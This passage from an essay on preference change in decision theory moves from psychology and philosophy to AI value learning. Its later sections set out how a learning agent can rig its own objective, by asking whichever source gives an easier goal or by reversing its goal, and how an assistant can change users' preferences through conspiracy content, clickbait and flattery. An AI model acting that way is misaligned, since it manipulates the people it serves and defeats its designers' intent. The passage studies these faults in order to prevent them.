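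Chen and Risen objected in 2010 that the spread would appear even if nobody's preferences changed, because a ranking is an imperfect measure of what someone likes and their choice gives further evidence about it. In an example with invented numbers, many subjects rank print A 7th and print B 9th, and 80 per cent of them really prefer A. When this group ranks the prints again, they put A three places above B on average. The other 20 per cent really prefer B and put it two places above A on average. The average gap in favour of A is 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 2 = 2 places, the same as in the first ranking.

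Now suppose each subject chooses the print she really prefers with probability 0.9. Then 74 per cent choose A, and their average gap is 2.86 places, which gives a spread of 0.86. The rest choose B. On average they now put B 0.46 places above A, when they had put it two places below, so their spread is 2.46. The average over everyone is

0.74 × 0.86 + 0.26 × 2.46 = 1.28 places

although no one has changed her mind about anything. The rankings do not drift until the experimenter sorts the subjects by what they chose.

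A control group that ranks twice without choosing does not remove the problem. Chen and Risen report that about a quarter of subjects choose the item they had ranked lower, and that researchers commonly drop these subjects before comparing the groups. In the example, dropping them would leave a spread of 0.86 in the choice group and zero in the control group. Chen and Risen also ran experiments in which subjects did both rankings before they chose. The spread still appeared, so the choice cannot have caused it.

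According to *When Flexibility Is Stable*, Brad Sagarin and John Skowronski showed that the objection matters less the more random the choices are. In the example, the spurious spread falls from 1.28 to 0.64 if subjects choose the print they prefer with probability 0.7, and to zero if they choose at random. In *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, Alós-Ferrer and Shi showed that Chen and Risen's theorem is incorrect as stated, though they recovered part of it. But the example does not depend on the theorem, and it shows that a positive spread alone does not prove that choosing changed the subjects' preferences.

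Later experimenters looked for choices that could not reveal a preference. Sharot (2010) used "blind" choices, in which subjects believed they were choosing but were not. Their ratings still shifted towards what they thought they had chosen. Johansson (2013) used choice blindness, in which an experimenter secretly gives people the option they rejected and many accept it as their own choice. He also concluded that choices can affect later preferences. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021) pooled studies designed to avoid Chen and Risen's problem and concluded that choice changes preferences and does not merely reflect them.

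*Do Choices Affect Preferences?* argues that some of the newer tests are invalid too, and reports an experiment that asked subjects to compare the items directly and found no effect of choice. *Does choice change preferences?* lists unreliable measures of preference, hypothetical choices and deception among the common faults of this literature. PsyPost's *Our preferences change to reflect the choices we make* describes a study in which people still rated holiday destinations higher three years after choosing them, but not if a computer had told them which to choose. That contrast alone does not answer Chen and Risen's objection, because an instructed choice gives no information about the subject's taste.

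Sharot's and Johansson's results make it fairly likely that choosing can change how people rate things, but they do not show that it changes what people want. A subject who believes she picked a destination may reason that she must have liked it, and raise her estimate of its value. She would then be updating her beliefs about a fixed taste, using a choice she never made as evidence. A blind choice rules out an earlier preference as the cause of the spread in ratings, but it does not distinguish a changed taste from a mistaken belief about an unchanged one.

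### Models of preference change

Some changes in preference are hard to describe as learning of any kind. *Preference Change* (Cadilhac, Asher and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a smoker who stops because her friends nag her. At first she still craves cigarettes, but after some months she dislikes them, though she has learned nothing new about smoking. Strohmaier and Messerli survey several models of such changes, some of which cover only what else must change when one preference does.

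In Sven Ove Hansson and Till Grüne-Yanoff's model, a person who revises one preference changes as few others as consistency allows. Suppose the shopper ranks apples first, bananas second and cherries third, and then comes to prefer cherries to apples. She could move cherries to the top or apples to the bottom. Each option reverses two of her three pairwise preferences, so counting reversals does not decide between them. Hansson breaks such ties by marking some alternatives as "loosened", which means that preferences about them change first. If a bad apple changed her mind, apples would be loosened, and she should move them to the bottom.

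Bradley's model uses degrees of desirability. Let A₁, …, Aₙ be a complete set of propositions, and let V and V′ be the agent's desirabilities before and after the change. P′ is her new probability function, and V(B | Aᵢ) is how much B adds to the desirability of Aᵢ. Then

V′(B) = [V(B | A₁) + V′(A₁)] · P′(A₁ | B) + … + [V(B | Aₙ) + V′(Aₙ)] · P′(Aₙ | B)

Suppose a banana lunch is sweet with probability 0.8. A sweet lunch has a desirability of 1 and any other lunch −1. A banana adds 1 to the desirability of a sweet lunch and nothing to that of any other lunch. The banana's desirability is therefore 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × (−1) = 1.4. If the shopper takes up running and begins to crave sugar, the desirability of a sweet lunch might rise to 3 and that of any other lunch fall to −3. The banana's desirability would then be 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × (−3) = 2.6. We can use the formula to calculate how her craving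 changes the banana's desirability, but not to explain why running made her crave sugar.

Dietrich and List do try to explain where changes in preference come from. In their model, an agent has a fixed ranking of sets of properties, but only some properties motivate her at a given time. Suppose the shopper ranks sweetness above health, and health above having neither. An apple is healthy and a banana is sweet. If both properties motivate her, she prefers the banana. If she stops caring about sweetness, she prefers the apple because only health still motivates her. Strohmaier and Messerli object that the fixed ranking is itself a kind of preference. The model therefore doesn't explain how someone could come to rank health above sweetness, the sort of change they most want to explain.

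They propose that people are committed to their preferences to different degrees, and that commitment is not the same as strength. A fickle lover has a strong preference that does not last. Most people only slightly prefer having $1,010 in the bank to having $1,000, but it would take something like a religious conversion to reverse that preference. In the model, an experience changes a preference only if its intensity is at least as great as the agent's total commitment to the preferences they would have to give up. Suppose two medical students, Doyle and Paris, both prefer medicine to physics, and both see a patient die, an experience with an intensity of 7. Doyle's commitment is 6, so he switches to physics, while Paris's is 8, so she stays in medicine.

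This gives a plausible reason not to change careers over a paper cut. But the explanation is circular unless psychologists can measure intensity and commitment separately from the change itself. Otherwise, we know that Doyle's commitment was below 7 only because he switched. Strohmaier and Messerli acknowledge that measuring intensity and commitment would be a considerable challenge.

### A free taste worth refusing

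An agent who expects her objective to change can have a reason to avoid free evidence. Suppose the shopper values an apple at 5, both now and later, and currently values a banana at 4. A free taste would teach her nothing but would make her later self value the banana at 7. If she refuses the taste, she buys the apple. If she accepts, she will buy the banana, which is worth only 4 by her present objective. By that objective, the taste leaves her worse off by 1, so she should be willing to give up as much as 1 to avoid it.

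Good's theorem does not apply here, because she will choose by the later objective but is judging the plan by the present one.

A taste that both informs her and changes her may still be worth having. In the earlier example of the informative taste, the banana was worth 7.07 if the taste was pleasant and 2.16 if it was not, and the chance to taste before buying raised her expected utility from 5 to 5.775. If the taste also adds an amount d to the value her later self places on the banana, she still buys the banana after a pleasant taste. After an unpleasant one, she buys the apple as long as 2.16 + d is below 5, so the taste keeps its full value if d is less than 2.84. If d is more than 2.84, she buys the banana even after an unpleasant taste, and by her present objective the plan is worth only 4.

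A shopper who is only learning what she likes has no reason to turn down a free and harmless sample. If she turns one down, she may expect it to change her tastes, although she may just be in a hurry. Her refusal therefore gives an observer some evidence about whether she is only learning her tastes or expects them to change, which a record of her purchases does not.

*Uncertain preferences in rational decision* (2020) argues that uncertainty about one's preferences should have the same role in choice as uncertainty about facts. Its formula excludes cases in which an act affects the preferences, such as that of the shopper offered this sample.

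### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

Now suppose the uninformative sample is pleasant in itself and adds 0.5 to the value of whatever she buys afterwards. By her present objective, the best plan, worth 5.5, is to taste the banana and then buy the apple. But after tasting the banana, she will want to buy it instead. Economists and philosophers have proposed different rules for someone in this position.

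| Rule | What she does | Value by her present objective | Value by the changed objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Tastes, then buys the banana | 4.5 | 7.5 |
| Sophisticated | Refuses the taste, buys the apple | 5 | 5 |
| Resolute | Tastes, then buys the apple | 5.5 | 5.5 |

A naive chooser starts on the plan that looks best now and drops it when another looks better. A sophisticated chooser predicts what she will do later and considers only plans she will carry out. Peter Hammond drew this contrast in 1976, using the example of a potential addict who would like to try a drug and then stop. Earlier, in 1955, the economist Robert Strotz studied people whose spending plans change merely because time passes, and he recommended sophisticated planning to those who cannot bind themselves. If the shopper can bind herself, for example by paying for the apple before she tastes, she should do so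 for any fee below 0.5.

Edward McClennen defended resolute choice in his 1990 book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*. A resolute agent keeps to a plan because she adopted it, even if she would now choose otherwise. In the example she does better than the sophisticated agent by both objectives, 5.5 against 5, and she pays no fee. This is a strong argument for becoming a resolute person, but less clearly a reason to buy the apple once she has tasted the banana. She would then be choosing 5.5 over 7.5 because of a preference she no longer has.

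In 1974 the engineer Hans Witsenhausen discussed a simpler rule called assumed permanence. At each decision the agent acts as if her present preferences will last, even if she knows that they may not. In the example, she chooses the same way as the naive chooser. The rule does no harm when her choice today neither affects how her tastes will change nor limits what she can choose tomorrow. For example, if her tastes change only with age and she buys each lunch separately, she can safely assume permanence every day.

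The values in the first column all assume that her present objective is the right one to plan by. Two cases from the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn, which Cadilhac and colleagues retell, suggest that it isn't always. In one, a man is excited about an expensive holiday. He can book it tonight or sleep on it, and there is an even chance that by morning he will no longer think it worth the price. In the other, a man at a market is sure that nothing there is worth buying. He can ignore the hawkers or listen to them, and if he listens there is an even chance that they will change his mind. The two decision trees are identical. By each man's present objective, booking tonight or ignoring the hawkers is worth 1, and sleeping on it or listening is worth 0.5. But it seems sensible to sleep on the holiday and to ignore the hawkers.

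Cadilhac and colleagues explain the difference by a preference for not being impulsive, which a decision tree omits if it values only final outcomes. The drift test suggests another explanation. Each man expects his valuations to move in a known direction, so he cannot think that he is simply learning from a sound starting point. The man with the holiday distrusts his judgement tonight, and the man at the market distrusts the judgement he would have after listening. The test shows each man that something is wrong, but not which of his two judgements to trust.

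### Paying to change and change back

In a money pump, an agent accepts each of a series of trades and ends up with what she started with, but less money. According to Strohmaier and Messerli, philosophers have used money pumps since 1955 to argue that preferences should be transitive. A similar argument applies to changes of taste that an agent does not plan for. Suppose the shopper has a banana, worth 4 to her, and a trader offers to exchange it for an apple, worth 5 to her, for a fee of 0.5. She accepts, because 5 − 0.5 is more than 4. Her taste then changes, and the banana is now worth 7 to her. The trader offers to swap back for another 0.5, and she accepts again. She has her original banana and has lost 1. By both her old and new objectives, she would have done better to refuse both trades.

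One reply is that the argument shows a fault in her foresight, not in the change itself. A sophisticated chooser who knew her tastes would change would refuse the first trade, because she would see that it leads back to the banana. If she did not know, the trader could be sure of a profit only if he knew more about her future tastes than she did. His profit would not show that she was irrational, since someone who knows which horse will win can also take money from a perfectly rational gambler.

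Another reply is that people who learn also pay to reverse their choices. A shopper who swaps her banana for an apple, finds out from a friend's slice that she loves bananas, and pays to swap back is unlucky but not irrational. The trader can count on the second fee only if he knows which way her valuation will change. If the banana's value to her could as easily have fallen to 1 as risen to 7, she might have kept the apple.

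Finally, the loss may show only that two objectives conflict. If one member of a couple pays to have a wall painted blue and the other pays to have it painted white again, they have wasted their money, but each may have coherent tastes. The shopper at noon and the shopper in the evening are in a similar position, except that they share the same money and the noon shopper could have planned for the evening one. The argument therefore gives her a good reason to plan for changes she can foresee, but it does not show that her tastes should never change.

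### Transformative experience

Planning for a later self is harder when we cannot tell what that self will want. In her 2014 book *Transformative Experience*, the philosopher L. A. Paul argued that we face this problem in some of life's largest decisions. She calls an experience epistemically transformative if nobody can know what it is like without having it. A first taste of Vegemite, a yeast spread, is a small example. An experience is personally transformative if it changes what someone most cares about. Having a first child may be both.

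Paul thinks that people normally value an outcome by imagining themselves living through it. A woman who has no children cannot do this for parenthood. Without a utility for parenthood, she can't calculate the expected utility of having a child, so she can't use decision theory to decide whether to have one.

Pettigrew, in *Transformative experience and decision theory*, answers by treating the chooser's utility function as an unknown fact, much as Cyert and DeGroot did for the consumer who does not know her tastes. The chooser needs only a probability for each utility the experience might have, which she can assign without imagining the experience, using evidence from other people. In an example from Strohmaier and Messerli, 40 per cent of parents put the utility of having children at 2 and 60 per cent at 4. If she has no reason to think herself unusual, her expected utility from having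 children is 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 4 = 3.2.

Social pressure may lead parents to say they are glad to have children when they are not. The blog post *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory I* replies that Bayes' rule can account for this through the likelihoods. Suppose a parent is equally likely to be glad or sorry, glad parents always say they are glad, and 60 per cent of sorry parents also say they are glad. Then hearing a parent say she is glad raises the probability that she is telling the truth from 0.5 to only 0.5/0.8, or 0.625.

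The post also considers someone with no evidence at all, who thinks Vegemite might have a utility of −100, −50, 10, 20 or 30. Equal priors over these utilities give an average of −18. But there might be fifteen different tastes worth −50 to her and only one taste for each of the other utilities, in which case equal priors over the nineteen tastes would give an average of about −42. This is the partition problem again, and the post replies that Bayesians already faced it before transformative experiences came up. That seems right, although it won't reassure someone deciding whether to have a child.

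Paul's main objection is that such a choice would not be authentic, because someone who decides by survey results is not deciding from her own point of view. Pettigrew agrees that it would be alienating to replace one's own values with the majority's, but he denies that this is what the survey is for. Suppose 70 per cent of respondents put a high utility on being a parent, and someone reading the survey takes 0.7 as the probability that she would too. If she then learns that the respondents differ from her in every other respect, she will drop the figure, because she was using their answers as evidence about herself. This reply is convincing, but the utilities people report still have to be on a common scale, and Yoaav Isaacs objects that one person's 4 need not mean the same as another's.

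Paul proposes choosing by revelatory value, which is how much one wants to find out what the new life is like, whatever it turns out to be. Strohmaier and Messerli find this hard to reconcile with her demand for authenticity, because she ties authenticity to imagining the outcome, and a choice based on revelatory value doesn't involve imagining it.

The unknown feeling may also matter less than Paul supposes. In a model by Kevin Reuter and Michael Messerli, a woman gives a weight of 0.4 to her partner's wishes, 0.35 to money and 0.25 to what parenthood would feel like. Her partner wants a child, and money favors neither option, so each gets half of its weight. Even if the feeling counts entirely against having a child, having one scores 0.4 + 0.175 = 0.575 and not having one scores 0.175 + 0.25 = 0.425, so she can decide without knowing how parenthood will feel. Reuter and Messerli found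 that people do give fairly low weights to the feeling, but Vladimir Chituc and colleagues replied that this may be because the feeling is hard to evaluate, not because people think it unimportant.

### Weighing past, present and future selves

Knowing one's future utilities would not settle a personally transformative choice. Pettigrew imagines knowing that he values time with friends more than time with a family, and that he would reverse this if he adopted a child. Adopting is the worse option by his present utilities but the better one by the utilities he would have as a parent.

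Isaacs thinks that an agent should use her present utilities. If her later self would want the opposite of what she wants now, she may try to stop that self from getting it. A defender of this view can add that a considerate person's present preferences already take her future ones into account, so counting the future ones separately would count them twice. Strohmaier and Messerli reply that people sometimes resent what they expect to become. A man who loves his work may save less to keep his older self from retiring to go fishing, and his present preferences then don't give fair weight to what his older self will want.

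Edna Ullmann-Margalit suggested that we ask which preferences we would prefer to have. This helps an addict who wishes he did not want the drug. But preferences about preferences can change too. Pettigrew points out that he now prefers to value friends above family, but would probably prefer the reverse as a parent.

His own proposal is a weighted sum. Let u₁, …, uₙ be the agent's utility functions at the different times of her life, and let β₁, …, βₙ be weights that are not negative. The utility of an outcome x is

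U(x) = β₁ · u₁(x) + … + βₙ · uₙ(x)

Suppose the shopper deciding about the pleasant free sample valued a banana at 2 and an apple at 5 as a child. If she gives her past, present and future selves weights of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, a banana after the sample is worth 0.1 × 2 + 0.7 × 4 + 0.2 × 7 = 4.4. The pleasure of the sample raises this to 4.9, which is less than the 5 she gets by refusing it and buying the apple. If the weights are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, the total is 5.2 and she should accept the sample, even though she knows it will make her buy the banana.

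The result depends heavily on the weights, and Pettigrew tries to set out what determines them in his later book, *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019). As Strohmaier and Messerli explain, he gives another self more weight the more closely it is connected to the present one through shared memories, beliefs and values. Otherwise, a student who despises money would have to train for business because he might one day care about being rich, and he would feel alienated from his own decision. A past self can also get some weight if it made sacrifices that benefit the present self.

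In the earlier paper, Pettigrew saw a danger in giving more weight to selves with similar values. If he decides not to adopt because his values as a parent would be so unlike his present ones, he thinks that "something has gone wrong". The rule would favour whatever he values now, even against later values that he regards as permissible. It is hard to see how a single rule about similarity could avoid both problems, because the student and the prospective parent are equally far from their later selves. The difference seems to be that the student thinks his later values would be worse, and the weights cannot supply that judgement about which values are better.

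The sum also needs a common scale for all the selves. Pettigrew argues that comparing my own selves is easier than comparing different people, because my future self will know my present mind better than even my close friends do. But people often misremember how much they enjoyed something, so the past utilities may be as uncertain as the future ones. The scale matters most when one possible future self has extreme tastes. In Strohmaier and Messerli's example, Anne wants to travel but might come to prefer settling down with a child. With weights of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, travelling wins by 1.6 to 1.4. If she then splits the future weight of 0.3 equally between that later self and another who would value settling down at 5 instead of 2, settling down wins by 1.85 to 1.6, even though she is no more likely than before to end up preferring it.

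## When the agent's choices steer what it learns to want

An agent who expects her tastes to change may be able to choose what they change into. For example, a shopper who picks an adviser for his inexpensive tastes accepts his answer about what to want, as a learner does, but she selected him knowing what it would be. Computer scientists have worked out some of the mathematics of this problem because they want to build agents that learn an objective from people while acting on it.

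Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, proposed an agent of this kind, which he called a value learner. Its designers do not give it a utility function. They specify what counts as evidence about the right one, and the agent picks the action a that maximises

Σ P(h | a) · [P(u₁ | h) · u₁(h) + … + P(uₙ | h) · uₙ(h)]

where the sum runs over every complete history h of actions and observations that could follow a. The bracket looks like adaptive utility, but its weights depend on a history that includes the agent's own actions. In Houlding's theory, the shopper's lunches can reveal her taste but not alter it. Dewey's formula leaves that open. If the designers' rule for evidence lets the agent shift the weights in a direction it can predict, it can raise the total by making an easily satisfied utility function more probable.

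### Asking a parent about a career

In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) define two properties that protect against this incentive to different degrees. A reward function is an objective defined over complete histories, and a learning process is any rule that gives each reward function R a probability P(R | h) after each complete history h. Like Dewey's agent, theirs tries to score well on whichever reward function it ends up with.

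In their example, a child is unsure whether to become a banker or a doctor. She can ask her mother or her father, and she takes the answer as final. Rewards come more easily to bankers, so the banker's reward function, R_B, gives her 10 and the doctor's, R_D, gives her 1, whichever parent she asks.

A policy π is a rule that tells the agent what to do at every point. For each policy, the child can calculate the average of the reward functions she might end up with:

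Σ P(h | π) · [P(R_B | h) · R_B + P(R_D | h) · R_D]

The learning process is *unriggable* if this average is the same for every policy, whatever has happened so far. This is the martingale property with a further demand, that nothing the agent does can move the average. The process is *uninfluenceable* if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment, so that her actions can do no more than reveal those facts. Formally, each possible environment μ must fix a probability P(R | μ) for each reward function, such that after every complete history

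P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h)

where the sum runs over the environments. Which of these properties the child's learning process has depends on what she believes about her parents.

| The child's prior | Average if she asks her mother | Average if she asks her father | Property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both say "banker" or both say "doctor", 1/2 each | ½R_B + ½R_D | ½R_B + ½R_D | Uninfluenceable |
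| All four pairs of answers, 1/4 each | ½R_B + ½R_D | ½R_B + ½R_D | Unriggable but influenceable |
| Mother says "banker", father says "doctor", for certain | R_B | R_D | Riggable |

Under the first prior, the parents' shared opinion is a fact about the world, and the child can learn it by asking either of them. Under the third, she learns nothing from asking because she already knows both answers. Her choice of which parent to ask determines her career, and she asks her mother because 10 is more than 1.

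The second prior is harder to classify. Suppose her mother would say "banker" and her father "doctor". If she asks her mother, she becomes certain of R_B without knowing what her father thinks, so R_B must be right even in this environment. If she asks her father, the same reasoning makes R_D right. They cannot both be right, so the environment alone does not determine her career, which also depends on whom she asks. However, she cannot use this to push the result towards banking, because each parent is equally likely to give either answer.

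### Reversing a goal

An agent can still exploit an unriggable process if it can change how its goal depends on the facts. In another example from Armstrong and colleagues, a coin flip decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess. The agent normally wants its own side to win, but before the flip it can reverse its reward function so that it will want the other side to win. Either way, the probability that it will want white to win is 1/2, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so an agent that maximises its expected reward will reverse its goal and then play to lose.

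This doesn't show up in the averages, just as the illness that swapped two of the shopper's tastes didn't. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, had already found that a condition on averages was too weak. He first required that no action change the expected probability of any utility function, which he called "conservation of expected ethics". He then imagined an agent that is unsure whether it should produce cakes or deaths. It can make either three of the easy one or one of the hard one, and it will learn which is easy before it acts. At equal priors, it expects 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 from making the easy one. If a reliable source is going to tell it that the hard one is right, it expects only 1, so it would rather not listen. Yet the probability of each utility function is 1/2 whether it listens or not.

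Armstrong therefore strengthened the condition so that it must hold given any fact. This rules out the chess trick because, given that the coin lands heads, the reversal moves the probability that the agent wants white to win from 1 to 0. He was unsure how to build an agent that satisfies the stronger condition, and thought it might be too strong to be useful.

Armstrong and colleagues prove that the gap between the two properties closes if the set of environments is large enough. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Conversely, for every unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one, over a possibly larger set of environments, that predicts the same observations and gives the same average reward function after every history. The two processes therefore lead to the same best behaviour. For the child with four equally likely pairs of answers, the new process assigns these reward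 functions:

| Mother's answer | Father's answer | Reward function |
|---|---|---|
| Banker | Banker | 1.5R_B − 0.5R_D |
| Banker | Doctor | 0.5R_B + 0.5R_D |
| Doctor | Banker | 0.5R_B + 0.5R_D |
| Doctor | Doctor | 1.5R_D − 0.5R_B |

If her mother says "banker", the first two rows are equally likely and average to R_B, as they should. But in the first row the child wants to do badly as a doctor, an objective that was never one of her candidates. The theorem shows that she acts as if she were discovering a fixed objective, but she might not recognise it. For the chess player, the larger set also has to include environments in which the coin lands differently depending on whether the player has reversed its goal. The equivalence holds mathematically, but it gives little reassurance to someone who cares which objectives were candidates.

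### Paying for an easier goal

Suppose the child knows that her mother will say "banker" and her father will say "doctor", and that both reward functions subtract 1 for asking her mother.

| | By the banker's reward function | By the doctor's reward function |
|---|---|---|
| Ask her mother | 9 | 0 |
| Ask her father | 10 | 1 |

Asking her father is better in both columns. But the child asks her mother, because she compares the 9 she will get as a would-be banker with the 1 she will get as a would-be doctor. Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty. They prove that the best policy under an unriggable process never does it. The best policy under a riggable process need not do it either, but one can always replace the process's reward functions with others, without changing how they mix, so that the best policy does.

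An agent may also refuse to ask. Armstrong's earlier paper has a simpler version of the cake example, in which the agent can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and can first ask which is right. Without asking, it would cause the three deaths, which are worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 to it. If it has no idea what the answer will be, asking is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, so it asks. If it has worked out that the answer would be "cake", asking is worth only 1, so it causes the deaths without asking. A Bayesian would have updated as soon as it knew what the answer would be. This agent keeps its equal priors until someone actually answers, so it expects more value from not asking.

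A more naive agent refuses to ask even when it cannot predict the answer, because it judges its later acts by its present weights. By those weights, a cake is worth 0.5 and three deaths are worth 1.5, so asking has an average value of 1. Dewey's agent avoids this error by using the weights it will have at the end. Armstrong separately criticizes Dewey for sometimes failing to distinguish worlds that look the same to the agent, which matters because two worlds with the same history may have different right answers.

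### Fixing the standard beforehand

Armstrong and colleagues have a remedy that works for any learning process. If we tell an agent to maximise the reward function that someone wrote in an envelope an hour ago, it cannot influence its objective. If we tell it to maximise whatever the envelope contains an hour from now, it can write its own. But we can also tell it to maximise what the envelope would have contained if we had never switched it on. It can still write a message, but the message is no evidence about what would otherwise have been there. In general, the designers choose a default policy π and let the reward function depend on what the agent would have learned by following it:

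P(R | μ) = Σ P(h | π, μ) · P(R | h)

Armstrong and colleagues tested this in a simulated grid of twelve squares. The agent can go one square north to collect money, worth 10 to a banker, or one square south to collect a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor. The father is one square west and the mother is two squares east. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1. An agent that asks neither parent gives the two careers equal weight. The default policy is to walk straight to the mother, so the counterfactual agent treats her answer as correct. The ordinary agent's scores in the table are also based on her answer.

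| The agent's prior | What the ordinary agent does | Its own estimate | Its score by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four pairs equally likely | Asks the father and obeys him | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
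| Parents agree, answer unknown | Asks the father and obeys him | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the ordinary agent walks to the mother to hear an answer it already knows, because the weight on banking becomes 1 only when it hears that answer. In the second row, it avoids hearing an answer it already knows. In the third row, it asks the father because he is nearer, and gets the wrong career half the time.

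These runs illustrate the theory more than they provide independent evidence for it, since the best policies can be worked out by hand. The third row also depends on the choice of default. If the default had been to ask the father, his answer would have been the correct one and the ordinary agent would have scored 5.2. The counterfactual method stops the agent from steering its objective, but somebody still has to choose a good default. Armstrong and colleagues accept that the designers must also settle many other things in advance, including what counts as a parent and as asking, because a process that people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable.

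Armstrong's 2015 paper offers a cruder remedy, which compensates the agent for changing its objective. When the agent switches from utility function u to v, its new objective becomes v, minus what it expects to achieve by v, plus what it would have expected to achieve by u. If it expected 10 from banking and 1 from medicine, a switch to medicine gives it the doctor's utility − 1 + 10, which it expects to be worth 10. It therefore has no reason to seek or resist the switch. In effect, it follows Witsenhausen's rule of assumed permanence. The drawback is that it will give up anything it is going to value later for a tiny gain by its present objective.

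### People whose objectives a machine can change

So far the agent has influenced its own objective. An agent that learns its objective from someone else can get the same result by influencing that person. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies an assistant whose actions can change the reward function of the person it serves. As in Houlding's work, θ stands for the person's state of mind, but here it can change from one step to the next.

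In one example from Carroll and colleagues, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob. Bob initially rates the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each later one at 100. If the system adds up Bob's ratings as he makes them, its best policy over three or more steps is to convert him and keep him converted. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for a simple class of cases, in which one action permanently changes the person's reward function. If the system can achieve a higher long-run average reward after the change than without it, then over a long enough period every optimal policy makes the change.

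A shorter planning period would protect Bob, but it doesn't always help. Clickbait gets attention at once and erodes trust later, so a recommendation system will choose it if it plans only one step ahead, but not if it plans further. Carroll and colleagues therefore compare eight ways of deciding whose evaluation should count.

| Whose evaluation counts | Main problem |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
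| The person's at the end | Ignores all earlier objections to the change |
| The person's at the start | Can lock in present wants |
| Those the person would have had without the system | Gives up on helping anyone improve on that course |
| The person's at each moment, as long as the system leaves their natural course of change alone | Often permits only inaction |
| The person's at the next step alone | Still allows influence that pays off at once |
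| One reward function that the designer thinks correct | Requires the designer to pick it |
| All those the person could come to have, none of which may rate the policy below inaction | Often permits only inaction |

The third answer resembles Hibbard's (2015) proposal, in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, to evaluate outcomes at one time from the perspective of people at another. If the system uses the perspective people had before it could influence them, it gains nothing by making them easier to please, but it may still change them. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life. An assistant that served his initial ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there while he was miserable.

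The last answer in the table is the paper's own proposal. A policy counts as unambiguously desirable if every reward function the person could come to have rates it at least as highly as doing nothing, and the system picks one that no other policy in this group improves on. This is a sound guarantee when a system's makers cannot tell good influence from bad. But any possible self can rule a policy out, including Bob the conspiracy theorist, and in his case the rule permits only inaction.

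Carroll and colleagues assume that the system knows all the reward functions and how they change. Their results show what a perfect optimiser would do, not how often existing products change what people want. But they argue that recommendation systems trained on clicks come closest to the first answer, and chatbots trained on people's ratings of finished replies to the second. Some chatbots' flattery would fit this reading, since flattery can improve a rating.

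*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes random-assignment experiments in which subjects learn a reward function and then say which of two stretches of behaviour they prefer. The researchers try to bring these answers closer to the preference model that a learning algorithm assumes. In one experiment they show subjects how each stretch scores under the reward function, and in others they train subjects to work out such scores themselves. They want to change how people apply an objective, not the objective itself, but an algorithm given only the answers could not tell which had changed.

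### When steering one's objective is a fault

People often influence their own objectives without doing anything wrong. Someone who takes up the piano may expect to care more about music in a year, and may want that change. Her learning process is riggable by the definitions above, because the average of her later objectives depends on whether she takes lessons.

The fact that she pays for the change doesn't settle the matter either. Suppose an apple is worth 5 to the shopper and a banana 4, and that a course of tastings costs 1 and would raise the value of a banana to 7. Taking the course and then eating a banana is worth 3 by her old objective and 6 by her new one. Eating a banana without the course is worth 4 and 7 respectively. The course makes the banana worse by both objectives, as in the case of the child who pays to ask her mother. But if the shopper wants a lunch she will enjoy,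 she can't get the 7 without the course, because she wouldn't have the taste for bananas. A single fixed objective, defined over the fruit and her taste together, values the course and a banana at 6, an apple at 5 and a banana without the course at 4, so by changing her taste she gets more of what she has wanted all along.

The child's choice can be just as sensible. If the 10 and the 1 measure how content she would be in each career, and contentment is her goal, she should become a banker and has no need to ask anyone. But if she wants to know which career is right for her by some other standard, the fact that one reward function is easier to satisfy is no evidence in its favour. Letting that fact guide her would be like choosing the easiest driving test to find out whether she drives well.

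Carroll and colleagues also consider a version of the Bob example in which the numbers stay the same, but the system coaxes him into going running, which he hates at first and later loves. Many people would approve of this influence, though it seemed sinister in the first version. They point out that the mathematics is the same in both versions, so no condition on the learning process alone can separate them.

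If the child has no settled calling and neither career is objectively right for her, no fact about the environment could make her learning process uninfluenceable. The counterfactual remedy would bind her to whatever her mother happened to think. It seems better to let her try things and develop her preferences as she does. But she can't count the result as a discovery. If she becomes a contented banker because she chose banking, her contentment does not show that medicine would have been a mistake.

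When there is something to discover, the agent can ask herself whether she would consult the same person if she expected the less convenient answer. A child who asks her mother because her mother knows her best would still ask if she expected to hear "doctor", but a child who asks because she expects to hear "banker" would not. The test is useful but too strict, because people can fail it without deceiving themselves. For example, a man who has given up smoking may avoid friends who smoke because he expects them to revive the craving, though he would not avoid them if he expected them to put him off cigarettes.

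A participant in the LessWrong discussion *value learners and wireheading* suggests that we call the former smoker forward-thinking only because we side with his present values, and would call him self-sabotaging if we sided with his later ones. That is partly true, but the former smoker wants to stay healthy, and would want that even if smoking made him very easy to satisfy. The child who chooses to ask her mother because of the answer she will get has no reason that is independent of how easy her later self would be to please.

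## When a hypothesis was missing from the set

The child who asked her parents about a career considered only banking and medicine. If she would have been happiest as a carpenter, she couldn't have learned that from either parent's answer. The shopper has a similar problem. Her four hypotheses cover every combination of the banana being ripe or unripe and her liking bananas or not, but they all assume that the fruit is a banana. If the shop has been selling her plantains, all four hypotheses are false, and she can't find this out by conditioning, because Bayes' rule only divides probability among the hypotheses already in the set.

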